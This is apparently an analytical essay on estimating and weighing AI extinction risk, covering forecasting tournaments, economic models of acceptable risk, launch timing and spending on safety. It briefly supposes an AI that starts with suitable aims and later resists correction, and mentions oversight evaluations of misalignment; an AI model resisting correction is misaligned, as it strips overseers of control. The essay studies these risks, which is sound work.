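By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists 24.6%.

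Both groups also overestimated progress in clean technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and specialists 600,000. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than if they had assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate.

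The specialists were less surprised by AI's progress, but the scores are little evidence that their higher estimates of AI risk are better. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about the long term as those who did badly. Expecting faster progress also explains only part of the gap. When the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that AI would match all human abilities by 2070, their median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, still below the specialists' 3%. Most of the superforecasters apparently doubted that even very capable AI would kill everyone.

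The same evidence weakens the case for trusting superforecasters over specialists. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' lower figures, but calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high. How this gap changes the value of science depends on the weight given to future generations. More answers to the tournament's questions are due in 2030, but none will show how often civilisations like ours survive.

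### What the numbers are worth

Nobody has a record of past cases or an accepted theory from which to calculate the chance of extinction by AI. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of past fires, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact by counting craters and tracking orbits. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), and concluded that governments should not base policy on estimates of AI extinction risk.

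The format in which people estimate a risk can affect their answer more than their knowledge of the risk does. When the tournament's organisers surveyed members of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% if people answered in percentages and about one in 15 million if they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. The effect was probably smaller for specialists and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but the organisers did not test this. Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear war. This could be because they correctly see civilisation as fragile or because they are pessimistic by temperament.

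Selection affects the tournament as well as the surveys. Some 42% of its specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the specialists dropped out before the end, and those who stayed may not have been typical.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's broader objection, in *Democratising Risk* (2021), is that a small and unrepresentative group has shaped the study of existential risk around its own hopes for the future, which include advanced technology and an enormous population. If existential catastrophe means the loss of humanity's potential, estimating its probability requires a view of what humanity ought to become. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction risk separately from such ideals and to give the public more say in which risks to accept. They also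 worry that people could use speculative dangers to justify extreme measures, such as the surveillance Bostrom describes.

Their criticism applies most strongly to combined estimates such as the 25% from the 2026 summit, since respondents disagreed about whether disempowerment would be a disaster. It applies less to forecasts of how many people a pandemic will kill, because people with very different ideals can agree on how to count deaths. A wider range of participants would make the estimates more representative, though not necessarily more accurate.

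None of this makes the risk small, since poor evidence is as much a reason to doubt an estimate of 0.1% as one of 25%. But a single compromise figure would hide too much, because it depends heavily on how the estimates are averaged. The ordinary average of the 20% and 0.12% from the group of 22 is about 10%, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%. Forecasters use both methods. It is more honest to work out any decision with several estimates and see whether the answer changes.

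### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also take a positive view of AI's future. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because companies had to reorganise their work around it. They expect AI to spread gradually too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would give people time to find failures and keep control by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They regard a takeover by uncontrollable AI as speculative and prefer policies that make society more resilient to many kinds of harm.

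AI's unexpectedly quick success in mathematics does not refute this view, because an exam result does not show how fast hospitals or power companies will hand decisions over to AI. The view depends more on whether people will hold back from doing so. Competition could push companies to give AI systems wide powers before anyone has tested the safeguards, and a single badly controlled system might do great harm even if most of the economy changed slowly.

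Evidence about AI systems now in use is starting to replace some of the guesswork. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), which examines a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR agreed that the current risk of catastrophe from these models acting against human intentions is low, mainly because their capabilities are limited, but it offered this as a best guess rather than a firm finding.

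This is better evidence about the present than any survey, but it covers only one company's models and one kind of danger. It leaves out, for instance, someone deliberately using AI to design a pathogen. It also does little to settle the dispute about the rest of the century. Most people who put the risk by 2100 at 25% expect the danger to come from more capable systems, so they, like the sceptics, would have predicted a low risk in 2026. If limited capability is the main protection, each improvement in the models removes some of it, and developers will need safeguards that work on much more capable systems.

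## Weighing the gains against extinction for people alive today

To judge whether a technology is worth having, people need to know both the chance that it causes extinction and how large a chance its benefits would justify. Advanced AI could give people alive today more consumption and longer lives, and longer lives justify far more risk than extra consumption does. Leaving out future generations shows how much risk the present generation should take if it considers only itself.

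### Finding the break-even risk

Jones starts from what people pay to stay alive. Americans typically value a life at about $10 million, so a 40-year-old with 40 years left values each year at about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

In Jones's example, an AI makes everyone 10% richer for each year it runs, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for one more year raises consumption in every later year by 10%. It also adds a 1% chance of losing all those years, each worth six times its consumption, so the expected loss is equal to 6% of consumption. The gain is larger, so people should run it. In general, they should continue as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below g/d, where g is the growth rate and d is the yearly chance of extinction. Population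 size and the discount rate don't affect the decision, because they change the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

At 10% growth and a 1% hazard, g/d is 10. The value of a year of life starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, since extra goods matter less to them and extra time to enjoy those goods matters more. They should stop when it reaches 10, and gamma determines how soon that happens:

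- With gamma at 1, the value is 6 plus the natural logarithm of the rise in consumption, so it reaches 10 only after the 55-fold rise that takes 40 years.
- With gamma at 2, the value is 7 times consumption, minus 1, if today's consumption counts as 1. A 57% rise is enough, which is why people should stop after only four and a half years.
- With gamma at 3, a 27% rise is enough. It takes 2.4 years at a risk of 2%.

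If the hazard is 2% a year, g/d is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should stop rapid growth at once, whatever gamma is. With gamma at 1, doubling the hazard changes the best policy from 40 years of rapid growth to none. Jones made up both hazard rates as illustrations, and no existing forecast is accurate enough to distinguish between them.

The figure of 6 is also an American average. With gamma at 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the average and 13 to someone who consumes twice the average. At 10% growth, the poorer person should accept an extinction risk of up to 4% a year and the richer one up to 0.8%. Both face the same risk, so any common limit will be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

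### How fast AI might make the economy grow

At today's American consumption, the break-even hazard is one-sixth of the growth rate, so it depends on a growth forecast, and economists disagree widely about growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists some of the highest predictions. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for economies that double, which would mean 100% growth a year if it happened every year. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) contrasts another forecast by Amodei, of 10–20% a year, with one by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add 0.5% in total over a decade.

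| Extra growth a year | Basis | Break-even hazard a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Acemoglu's forecast, spread over ten years | 0.008% |
| 1.4% | US productivity growth doubles from its recent average | 0.23% |
| 4.5% | A middle case | 0.75% |
| 10% | Low end of Amodei's forecasts | 1.67% |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner's forecast | 5% |

The table uses extra growth because Jones's simple model assumes consumption stays level once the AI stops. If the economy would have grown by 2% a year anyway, an AI that raises growth to 4.5% adds 2.5 percentage points, and the break-even hazard falls from 0.75% to about 0.4%.

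Slower growth changes the later decisions as well. At 4.5% growth and a hazard of 1%, people should never start. At a hazard of 0.5%, they should run the AI for 67 years if gamma is 1, which carries a 28% risk of extinction, and for eight years if gamma is 2, which carries a 4% risk.

The effects recorded so far are much closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, but cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of such growth (Fortune, 2026). Haver Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of only 1.75% in the first half of 2026, even though business spending on technology rose at double-digit rates. Companies in a survey of 6,000 executives reported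 that AI had little effect on productivity over the previous three years, but they expected it to double productivity growth over the next three, according to a summary by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance.

These figures measure AI that companies have already put to use, so they don't rule out a later acceleration. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) explain why it might come suddenly. As long as people have to do some of the essential work, they limit how fast the economy can grow. If machines can do all of it, growth can approach the rate at which the world adds computing power, which Growiec and Prettner put at 20–30% a year. But essential work includes the most important decisions in companies, governments and armies. On their account, explosive growth therefore requires people to hand those decisions over to AI, which also creates the risk of extinction.

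If they are right, it is a mistake to combine the highest growth forecasts with the lowest estimates of risk, because an AI that added 30 percentage points to growth would probably be running much of the world. An AI that remains an ordinary tool might be safe and add a point or two.

The extra growth needed to justify the risk of extinction also depends on how that risk is spread over time. Suppose the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 3%, the specialists' median in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Spread evenly over 74 years, that is 0.04% a year, and AI would have to add only 0.25% a year to growth to justify it. If all of the risk came in a single decade, AI would have to add 1.8% a year during that decade. For a 25% chance of extinction, AI would have to add 2.3% a year if the risk were spread evenly, or 17% a year if it all came in one decade.

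### A single gamble

Many people who worry about AI expect most of the danger to come when the first very capable system comes into operation. Jones therefore has a second model, in which people either accept a one-time risk of extinction in exchange for faster growth afterwards, or refuse it and continue with growth of 2% a year.

With gamma at 2, a year of American life already scores 6 out of a possible 7. Jones discounts later years by 1% a year for impatience and another 1% for the chance of dying, so a person's whole future counts for about 50 years. (Jones's rate also allows for births, but the results are the same for a fixed population.) That future scores 325 with ordinary growth, because people approach the maximum slowly, and almost 342 with 10% growth. People who gamble on AI therefore risk everything for a gain of about 5%, and the highest risk they should accept is 4.9%. Even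 infinite consumption from the first day would raise the score only to the maximum of 350, which would justify a risk of 7.1%.

With gamma almost exactly 1, the limits on acceptable extinction risk are 35% for 10% growth and 93% for infinite consumption. With gamma at 1 or below, a promise of infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt the logarithmic case when the stakes are this large, even if that case works well for comparing ordinary incomes.

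Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter result. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, they find that people should accept an immediate extinction risk of 45% if gamma, the measure of risk aversion, is 1, but only 0.28% if it is 1.5 and about 0.001% if it is 2. They conclude that, at realistic levels of risk aversion, humanity should avoid AI that can replace all human work unless it is almost completely safe.

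This conclusion depends heavily on how they value life. They give a year of life zero value when consumption falls to the minimum needed to survive. Their results correspond to present consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, the minimum would be less than one dollar a year. Life today then looks almost perfect, so more consumption can hardly improve it. The last column of the table keeps their growth and discount rates but uses Jones's value of six years of consumption.

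| Gamma | Highest risk in Growiec and Prettner | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest risk if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | about 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | about 47,000 | 8% |

At $40,000 a year, a value of 430 makes one year of life worth $17 million, more than American policymakers assign to a whole life. The finding that tolerance falls as gamma rises still holds after the change, but the near-zero limits do not.

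Growiec and Prettner's other main addition is delayed extinction. An AI might begin with aims that suit people and then resist correction when circumstances change, or its rapid growth might have side effects that build up unnoticed. With gamma at 1.5, they calculate that people should accept certain extinction in exchange for 30% growth only if it comes at least 196 years later. With a year of life worth 6, the wait falls to about 63 years. At a 3% discount rate, the loss of everything after that date counts for less than the wealth that comes before it. Someone who would not give up the world of 2090 for that wealth should also reject the discount rate.

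Even a sound calculation would not determine what happens, because a few company heads and political leaders may decide for everyone. Growiec and Prettner suspect that such people have unusually little fear of the risk. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) similarly asks whether entrepreneurs accept large risks because their gamma is low.

### Why longer lives justify more risk

Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but an extra year of life still lets them enjoy everything they have. AI could also reduce the risk of ordinary death, which would offset some of the extinction risk it brings. If the yearly chance of dying from disease and accidents falls from 1% to 0.5%, AI could add a yearly extinction risk of up to 0.5% without shortening anyone's expected life. Jones points out in the slides that a person is equally dead whether cancer or AI kills them, so someone who cares only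 about survival should compare the total risk of death with and without AI.

In the single gamble with gamma at 2, halving the death rate raises the highest acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. The whole future counts for about 67 years instead of 50, and its score rises from 342 to 458. Almost all of the increase in acceptable risk comes from longevity. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%, people should still accept a risk of 26%. With gamma at 3, halving the death rate raises the limit from 1.9% to 26.5%.

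The assumption that AI would halve every death rate is a strong one. It doubles life expectancy in Jones's model, from 100 years to 200, and an AI capable of 10% growth might not be able to achieve that. New treatments would also have to pass clinical trials and reach people outside rich countries, which has taken decades in the past. If the cures arrive long after the danger, many of the people who took the risk will not live to receive them.

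### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's calculation counts years of life and leaves out consumption. The 97% limit comes from comparing the 40 years that the average person has left with the 1,400 expected with superintelligence. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, for example because ageing proved hard to stop, the limit would be 33%, since 40 is two-thirds of 60. If those 60 years were also twice as pleasant as life today, the limit would be 67%.

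The 97% limit depends on how people value distant years. At a discount rate of 3%, 1,400 expected years count as only about 33, and 40 years count as 18, which lowers the limit to 44%. Bostrom also considers people who value each additional year slightly less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, even if winning also paid $10,000. Studies in health economics suggest that people have a mild form of this preference, which lowers the limit from 97% to about 93% on its own, or to about 35% when combined with discounting.

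But besides launching now or never, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk is now 50% and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points, but in Bostrom's model 2.5% of people die during that year and lose their chance of a much longer life. The safety gain is larger at first but shrinks as the risk falls. After 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%, the gain equals the loss from these deaths, and people should launch then.

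The next table applies Bostrom's formula to other cases, without discounting.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | wait 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | wait 9.4 years | wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | wait 14 years | wait 14 years | wait 4.6 years |

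Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. If safety work is very fast, it is soon finished, and if it is very slow, most people would die before it made much difference. Discounting future years favors a longer wait, because it reduces the value of the centuries people might gain more than the value of the years they already expect. At a 3% discount rate, the wait in the 50% case rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can instead shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

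These waits are probably too short, because the model uses the same 2.5% yearly chance of death for everyone. That rate fits an average remaining life of 40 years but overstates how many people will die in the near future. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, and the rate among people now alive will rise only slowly as they age. If 1% died each year, the same formula would give a wait of 17 years instead of 9.4 and a risk at launch of 8% instead of 19%.

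In later versions of the model, the speed of safety research can change. Researchers may learn fastest just after they have built a system capable of superintelligence, when they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing before its full release, usually for months or a few years. Tests during the pause might show that the system is safer or more dangerous than expected, so it would be better to agree in advance on how to respond to the results than to fix a launch date. In the model, these tests can usually identify a terrible system, but they can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

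The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old or very ill has little time to wait, and someone who is poor or miserable has less to lose, so Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best date earlier. A medical breakthrough that slowed ageing without superintelligence would make waiting less harmful. If people expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch.

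### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the calculation replaces what people want with an estimate of what would make their lives longer and more pleasant. Many people also care about humanity's future and about those not yet born. Häggström expects that most people, if asked, would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

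The point about consent is strong, because everyone would bear the risk and only a few people would decide to take it. But voters would still have to decide whether the risk was worth taking, and a calculation like Bostrom's could help them. Häggström also notes that, in the model, launching immediately is sometimes the best choice even at a 95% risk. This is true if safety research makes no progress, because waiting then brings no benefit. If the risk fell by even 1% a year, the best wait under the formula would be about 31 years.

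Bostrom states several of the paper's limits himself. He considers only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. He treats timing as if someone could choose a date, although no one has that much control, and he recommends no particular policy. A pause could come too early and discredit later ones, move the work to less careful countries or military projects, or become permanent. Häggström thinks these disclaimers let Bostrom argue for speed and then deny having done so. The complaint has some basis, because the paper's opening comparison with risky surgery for a fatal disease carries no such qualification.

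Readers who commented on the paper made the same point, and some called indifference to humanity's survival sociopathic. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people can be one part of a more plausible moral view, and that philosophers normally work out one part at a time. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in later millennia. His critics answered that caring less about the future is very different from not caring at all, and pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries.

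A small concern for people not yet born can change the recommendation a great deal. In one reader's example, people would give up a tenth of their own expected life for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they could wait about 20 years instead of 9.4, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

Other objections hold even for someone who cares only about people now alive. The model counts expected years without regard to who gets them. If superintelligence killed 97.1% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each, average life expectancy would be slightly above 40 years, and the bargain would pass the model's test, though most people would call it mass murder. Jones's model has a related problem, which Jones acknowledges. It treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, but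 many people think the risk of extinction is worse.

The worst outcome in Bostrom's model is death, but a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The acceptable risk is lower if some failures, such as this one, are worse than death. It is also lower if only the rich can afford the new medicine, because most people would then face the same danger for a smaller benefit.

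Several readers asked how likely people are to live long lives without superintelligence, either through ordinary medicine or by having their bodies preserved until doctors can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait for superintelligence, but noted that anti-ageing research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for preservation. His paper shows how a medical breakthrough would change the timing but doesn't estimate its probability. This is a serious omission because the paper's figure of 40 more years of life without superintelligence assumes no such breakthrough.

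### Paying to reduce the risk

People can also pay to make AI safer without agreeing on whether to run it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same $10 million value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. If the danger will come within two decades, this could justify spending about 5% of output every year until then. In most of the cases Jones examines, it is worth spending at least 1% of output a year (roughly $300 billion for the United States), even if future generations count for nothing.

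Actual behaviour suggests a lower but still substantial figure. In an earlier draft, Jones (2025) estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At the same rate, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of a year's output, or 0.7% a year for two decades.

Growiec and Prettner get far higher numbers because they assume AI makes everyone rich. With gamma at 1, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, they find that removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. At that growth rate, people who gave up seven-eighths of their consumption would be back to today's level in about seven years. This result depends less on the value of life than their limits on risk do, falling only to 80% if a year of life is worth six years of consumption. It would be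 a poor guide to present budgets, however, because growth is not yet 30%.

By comparison, Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has surely grown since, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to reach 1% of American output. How much spending is justified depends on how far it reduces the risk. If $300 billion a year removed a tenth of a 1% risk, Jones's valuation would justify about half that amount, and the rate Americans accepted during the pandemic would justify about $20 billion.

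## Adding the interests of future generations

Extinction would end eight billion lives and prevent all later ones, so counting people not yet born makes survival matter far more. Counting them also makes lasting improvements matter more, because many more people would enjoy them. Philosophers and economists who care equally about the future have therefore reached opposite conclusions about how fast technology should advance.

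### Delay against survival

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If an average star could support ten billion people, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare might therefore conclude that nothing matters more than speed.

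Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can bring forward the settlement of space by only years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 10 million expected years, and Bostrom thinks it would justify a delay of roughly that length. He concludes that the practical rule for a utilitarian is "Minimize existential risk!"

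The argument also works for much shorter futures. Suppose a technology would make life very good but has a 20% chance of killing everyone at launch, and ten years of safety work would cut that chance to 19%. Suppose also that the ten years of waiting are worth nothing and that humanity will end on a fixed date anyway, two assumptions that weaken the case for waiting. If that date is 1,000 years away, launching now gives 800 expected good years (0.80 × 1,000) and waiting gives 802 (0.81 × 990). If it is a million years away, the figures are 800,000 and about 810,000. Launching now is better only if the date is less than 810 years away.

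That threshold falls to 310 years if people are safe while they wait and their lives are half as good as they would be afterwards. If the end also comes ten years later, as the weapon does in Ord's example, waiting is better no matter how short the future is.

Counting future generations in this way strengthens the case for continued progress over a permanent halt, which would give up nearly all of the possible future. It weakens the case for faster progress unless faster progress is also safer, though a delay that doesn't improve safety is still a loss.

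### Faster science and engineered pandemics

The ten-year example assumes that delay makes people safer. Clancy tries to estimate the effect for one danger. He asks whether faster science is still worthwhile if it brings forward the period when small groups can design deadly viruses. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament suggest this period would begin in about 2037.

Clancy introduces the calculation with a parent who could delay the dangerous era by a year by pausing science for a year. Suppose the era adds a probability *d* to everyone's yearly chance of death. The pause spares the child one year of that risk. It also protects the grandchild, who would never be born if the child died, so the total benefit is 2*d* lifetimes. But the pause lowers the grandchild's lifetime welfare by 0.125% through lower income and by 0.26% through a shorter life. The benefit equals the loss when *d* is about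 0.19%.

In the full model, the benefits and harms of science balance if engineered viruses kill about 0.15% of people a year, or 0.13% in the version Clancy prefers, in which medical progress tapers off. A rate of 0.15% would mean one and a half times as many deaths every year as Covid-19 caused in 2021. The specialists' forecasts in the tournament imply a rate of only 0.0385%, and the superforecasters' imply 0.0021%. Before counting this danger, Clancy's preferred estimate is that a dollar spent on science is worth 69 times as much as a dollar given to someone on $50,000 a year. The danger lowers that to 68 times on the superforecasters' figures and 48 on the specialists', so science remains worthwhile on both.

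The possibility of extinction changes the result, because an extra year of danger puts the whole future at risk. Clancy measures the value of that future in years of the world's present welfare and calculates how large it would have to be for the extra risk to outweigh the benefits of science.

| | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of extinction from an engineered virus | 1 in 4,375 | 1 in 625,000 |
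| Break-even value of the future, preferred version | 95 years | about 19,000 years |
| Break-even value of the future, simpler version | 472 years | about 91,000 years |

On the specialists' forecasts, a year of science brings benefits worth about eight days of the world's present welfare. Multiplying eight days by 4,375 gives the first break-even figure, about 95 years. Most people probably hope civilisation will last more than another century, so on these forecasts the preferred version counts against faster science. On the superforecasters' forecasts, the break-even figure is 200 times as large.

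Better research might also make the dangerous era less deadly. The era lasts about 50 years on average in the model, so an extra year lengthens it by 2%, and a 2% cut in the yearly risk of extinction would offset that. Clancy estimates that a year of science reduces ordinary death rates by only about 0.26%, so an average year of research would not be enough.

Clancy thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, partly because participants who were good at predicting other people's answers were less worried. Among the specialists, the best fifth at this put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1%, while the worst fifth put it at 32%. If the specialists are right, Clancy sees an even chance that researchers have already made the crucial discoveries, so that slowing science would not delay the danger, and an even chance that faster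 science would end the danger sooner. That leaves a probability of about 6% (25% × 50% × 50%) that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction. Clancy concludes that faster science is very probably good, and that funders should treat speeding up science and reducing new dangers as separate goals.

A 6% chance could still decide the matter if the loss were large enough. Clancy acknowledges this but does not calculate the effect, distrusting models so far from historical experience. The 6% would tip the balance against faster science if the future were worth more than roughly 2,000 years of present welfare, using the preferred version's figures. But by the same reasoning, there is another 6% chance that the specialists are right and faster science shortens the dangerous period. If the two effects are equally large, they cancel, and the value of the future no longer affects the result.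 Clancy's advice therefore depends heavily on whether faster science would bring safety forward as much as danger.

### Cowen's case for growth

Cowen also rejects the idea that welfare matters less because it is distant in time, but he concludes that society should maximise the rate of sustainable economic growth, the central claim of his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he compares a healthy economy to a plant that keeps growing from its own seeds. Good ideas seldom disappear, so gains made now carry over into later years, and small differences in growth rates compound. If British incomes had grown by 0.5% a year over the past 200 years instead of 1.5%, they would have risen less than threefold rather than nearly 20-fold.

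Cowen argues that some acts, such as torturing innocent people, are wrong even if they would raise growth, and that growth must be sustainable rather than end in collapse. He writes in Cato Unbound that the discount rate on welfare need not be exactly zero, provided that the chance of a much better future carries decisive weight.

Cowen and Bostrom both take a long view but disagree about what faster progress achieves. In *Astronomical Waste*, it brings people to the same destination sooner, whereas Cowen thinks it makes every later year better. If growth is 0.1 percentage points a year faster for a century, people are about 10% richer from then on. This can be compared with raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% for people who are already ten times as rich as people today. With gamma at 1, and a year of present life worth 2 units as in Clancy's model, the extra growth is worth about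 twice as much as the extra survival, however long the future lasts. With gamma at 2 and Jones's values, the extra survival is worth about nine times as much as the extra growth, because people that rich gain little from more income.

If incomes eventually reach a ceiling, faster growth only gets people there sooner, so survival matters more than faster growth over any long future. When Wiblin, then research director at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked Cowen whether welfare would eventually level off, Cowen replied that the world would end first.

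Tyler Cowen advocates economic growth but is pessimistic about catastrophic risks. In Conversations with Tyler, he puts the chance that civilisation falls back to a much poorer and more violent state within 1,000 years at 10% or more, and the chance that two countries exchange nuclear weapons within 30 years at about 5%. He calls nuclear weapons the most important issue. But he thinks growth and stability usually go together, since poor societies are easier to conquer and have less to spend on science or defence. He also argues that most people know how to contribute to growth, while few can help prevent a nuclear war. Wiblin replies that people already earn money by making the economy grow, so an extra person may do more good by working on neglected dangers.

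Cowen also considers whether humanity could save itself by giving up advanced technology and living like Tolkien's hobbits. He thinks that only brutal totalitarians could bring this about and that trying might hasten the war it was supposed to prevent. In his words, "We can't just slam the brakes on the car". This is a good argument against an enforced return to simple living, but it has little bearing on a modest delay to one technology.

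He concedes that maximising growth is the wrong goal if civilisation will probably end soon. *Stubborn Attachments*, the Foresight Institute's summary of a talk he gave, acknowledges that existential risk far outweighs growth over extremely long periods. His case is therefore strongest for a future of moderate length. In the interview, he expects about ten billion people to live on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. In Clancy's model, a future of that length could justify opposing faster science under the specialists' forecasts, but probably not under the superforecasters'.

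### When high risk shrinks the future

The higher the existential risk in each century, the shorter the future humanity can expect. Thorstad (2022) therefore argues, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, that believing existential risk is high usually undermines the belief that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. Many writers hold both beliefs.

In the simplest model, every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected future is then worth (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries, which is four centuries at a risk of 20% and 49 at 2%. Eliminating only this century's risk would raise those totals to five and 50. The gain is one century in both cases, so eliminating this century's risk is worth the same whether that risk is 20% or 2%.

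If the risk stays at 20% in every later century, cutting this century's risk to 19% adds only five years to humanity's expected future, whereas Bostrom would accept a delay of 10 million years for one percentage point. The ten-year delay in the earlier example lost about eight years of good life, so it would no longer be worthwhile. Bostrom's figure holds only if people who survive the present danger will probably go on to survive for an extremely long time. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises calculations that confuse the risk over humanity's whole future with the risk in one period. At 20% a century, humanity has almost no chance of lasting a million years, and a policy that affects only one century can hardly change that.

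The value of the future might also grow, for example if later populations are larger. If it grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20%, and about 50,000 times as much when it is 0.2%. Assuming such growth therefore raises the value of reducing risk much more for people who think the risk is low than for people who think it is high.

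The best way to reconcile high risk with an enormous future is to suppose that the danger is temporary, a hypothesis called the "time of perils". The table uses results from *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, to show the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. Values are in multiples of the present century's value.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
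|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. *High risk, low reward* compares someone who faces a 20% daily chance of death for a weekend with someone who faces it for a year. The person facing it for a weekend should do a great deal to survive, but the person facing it for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

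Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser, but they rarely explain how wisdom would make extinction hundreds of times less likely. Settlements on other planets would help against asteroids, but an engineered virus or a hostile AI could probably reach them too. Thorstad finds an economic argument, that richer societies will buy more safety, stronger but still doubtful. Both versions set aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the danger by managing the other risks. This is a considerable gap, because many people who give high estimates expect AI to determine how the period ends.

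A reader of *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, objected that such arguments neglect uncertainty about the model itself. Suppose someone assigns a 99% chance to permanent danger and a 1% chance to the best case in the table. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 1.7 centuries, compared with 0.1 if the danger were certain to be permanent. If the later risk in the best case were a hundred times lower, the cut would be worth about 160 centuries. The objection is correct as far as it goes, but it has the same difficulty as Weitzman's fat tails, since the answer depends on how safe a future people are willing to imagine. Clancy points out that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy could be worth a million years of present welfare, which is enough to oppose faster science on the superforecasters' figures too.

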